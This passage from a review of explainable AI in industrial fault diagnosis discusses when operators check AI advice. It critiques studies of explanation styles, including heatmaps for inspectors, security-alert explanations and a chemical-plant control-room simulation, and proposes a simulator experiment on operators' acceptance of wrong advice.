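Suppose $e = 0.1$ and $C_w = 20$. Checking every reading on P-101 might reveal any error ($q = 1$), but if it takes 3 units of time during a busy shift, the operator will reasonably skip it, because the expected saving is only 2. If the display points to the suction gauge instead, checking that gauge might take only 0.2 units, which is worthwhile because it saves 0.5 on average in the earlier example ($q = 0.25$).

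A persuasive explanation instead changes the operator's estimate of $e$. If a fluent paragraph about bearing wear lowers that estimate from 0.1 to 0.03, the expected saving falls to 0.15 and the operator will skip even the cheap check, although the paragraph may contain no evidence about whether the diagnosis is right.

The errors in the moral-judgement experiment fit this account well. Readers can find a contradiction by reading the text and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but to spot an omission they have to think of something that is not there. The fact-checkers' behaviour fits too. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. In their own study, where each document was one click away in the same window, about two-thirds of participants opened every one.

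Other results fit less well with the idea that explanations help by making advice easier to check. Explanations that quoted the evidence should have made checking easier, but participants judged no better with them. They opened fewer documents, so they may have used the explanations to save effort instead. Among the people judging science problems, those who could not solve a problem at all should have gained little from a chain of thought they could not check, but their accuracy rose from 46.7% to 58.9%. The gain was close to that of people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, whose accuracy rose from 47.4% to 61.7%.

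None of these experiments varied how much effort checking took while keeping everything else the same, so the hypothesis is plausible but not established. Acting on it carries little risk, because placing a reading next to a claim helps an operator even if the theory turns out to be incomplete.

### Experiments with industrial users

The best-known industrial result predates the current generation of agents. Senoner and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration*, asked factory workers at Siemens to inspect electronic products for defects with the help of an image-recognition system. The workers did better when the system marked the suspicious area with a heatmap than when it gave only its assessment. This is close to an ideal case because the advice is easy to check. The inspector can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a defect,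 whereas checking a diagnosis of bearing wear requires opening the pump.

Security analysts' work is closer to fault diagnosis, since both involve sorting real problems from false alarms. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025), a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested four styles of explanation on 12 analysts and 12 students. Each person handled 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. Workload is scored from 0 to 100.

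| Style of explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual, with sliders to try other values | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

People were fastest with the written reasons, but novices sometimes accepted them without question. Counterfactuals took the longest and tired people the most, which is a drawback during an alarm.

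The study had no condition without an explanation, so it cannot show that any of these styles was better than none. The ranking is also less certain than it looks. With 96 decisions for each style, the 11-point gap between written reasons and the combined display has a standard error of about 6 points if the alerts were equally difficult, so the reported p-value of 0.002 seems too small. Rajhans's measure of "trust calibration" is a questionnaire score, which reflects how much trust people felt and not whether that trust was justified.

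*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, by Apak (2026), reports a study of experienced press-line operators in the car industry. They are the right participants for this question, but there were only three. Each dealt with four simulated faults using two displays, one that gave warnings and error codes and another that added causes, signs of confidence and recommended actions. Apak reports that the operators' trust was more balanced and their awareness of the situation better with the second display.

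The study measured accuracy, response time and workload, but the paper gives no figures for them, and its comparison table lists the author's expectations, not measurements. The operators met the same faults with both displays, so they may have learned from the first round. The second display recommended actions as well as giving reasons, so an improvement would not show that the reasons had helped. The study is a reasonable pilot for a larger one, but it can't support a conclusion about explanations.

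The most realistic setting was a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23. The groups received increasing amounts of support:

1. The first had the basic alarm system and procedures on paper.
2. The second also had a system that filtered out less important alarms.
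3. The third had the filter and procedures on the screen.
4. The fourth had all of this and an AI tool that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

With the AI tool, participants reacted and recovered faster when a pressure controller failed and when the nitrogen supply failed. They also set the pump more accurately during the nitrogen failure. In the hardest scenario, in which the reactor was at risk of overheating and alarms filled the screen, they acknowledged more alarms but showed no other clear improvement. The tool did not significantly change the rate of failed recoveries in any scenario.

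In that hardest scenario, the alarm filter lowered the failure rate compared with the basic system (p = 0.034). This suggests that showing operators less can also improve a control room, but the result could be due to chance because it was one of about 30 tests between the two groups.

Amazu and colleagues tested whether a tool helps, but did not test the effect of its explanations separately. The experiment also did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it provides little evidence about overreliance. It is mainly useful here as a warning that support that works when one thing fails may stop working when many alarms sound at once, because reading an explanation takes attention that an operator may not have.

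### How far laboratory results carry over

Trained operators differ from the participants in most of these experiments in ways that could make them better or worse at judging advice. They know the equipment and can check a gauge, so they should catch errors that a student would miss. They also have more at stake than 25 cents. But good advice can make them less alert. Half the answers in the science experiment were wrong, whereas an operator who has approved 40 good recommendations in a row has much less reason to examine the next one closely.

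Expertise may also make explanations less useful. Participants who said they immediately knew the answer to a science problem judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw only that answer. When they also saw an explanation, they were right between 61.5% and 79.2% of the time, depending on the type of explanation. These percentages probably rest on a few dozen judgements or fewer in each group, so the drop may not be real. If it is, an explanation could distract an experienced operator from a correct first impression.

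The exact percentages from the laboratory should therefore not be applied to a plant, but some of the broader findings seem more likely to hold there. Engineers are likely to miss omissions too, although their knowledge should help them notice some. A high helpfulness rating is weak evidence of better decisions wherever people cannot tell which advice was wrong.

A plant could find out more by using its training simulator. Engineers would mix wrong recommendations with right ones, show them to operators on two different displays, and record how often the operators accepted right and wrong advice. Reliably detecting a fall from 54% to 44% in how often operators accept wrong advice takes about 390 judgements of wrong advice per display. That means 39 operators per display if each judges ten wrong recommendations, and more if each person's judgements tend to be alike. Few plants have that many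 operators to spare, so several sites would have to share the work, or each operator would have to use both displays in random order.
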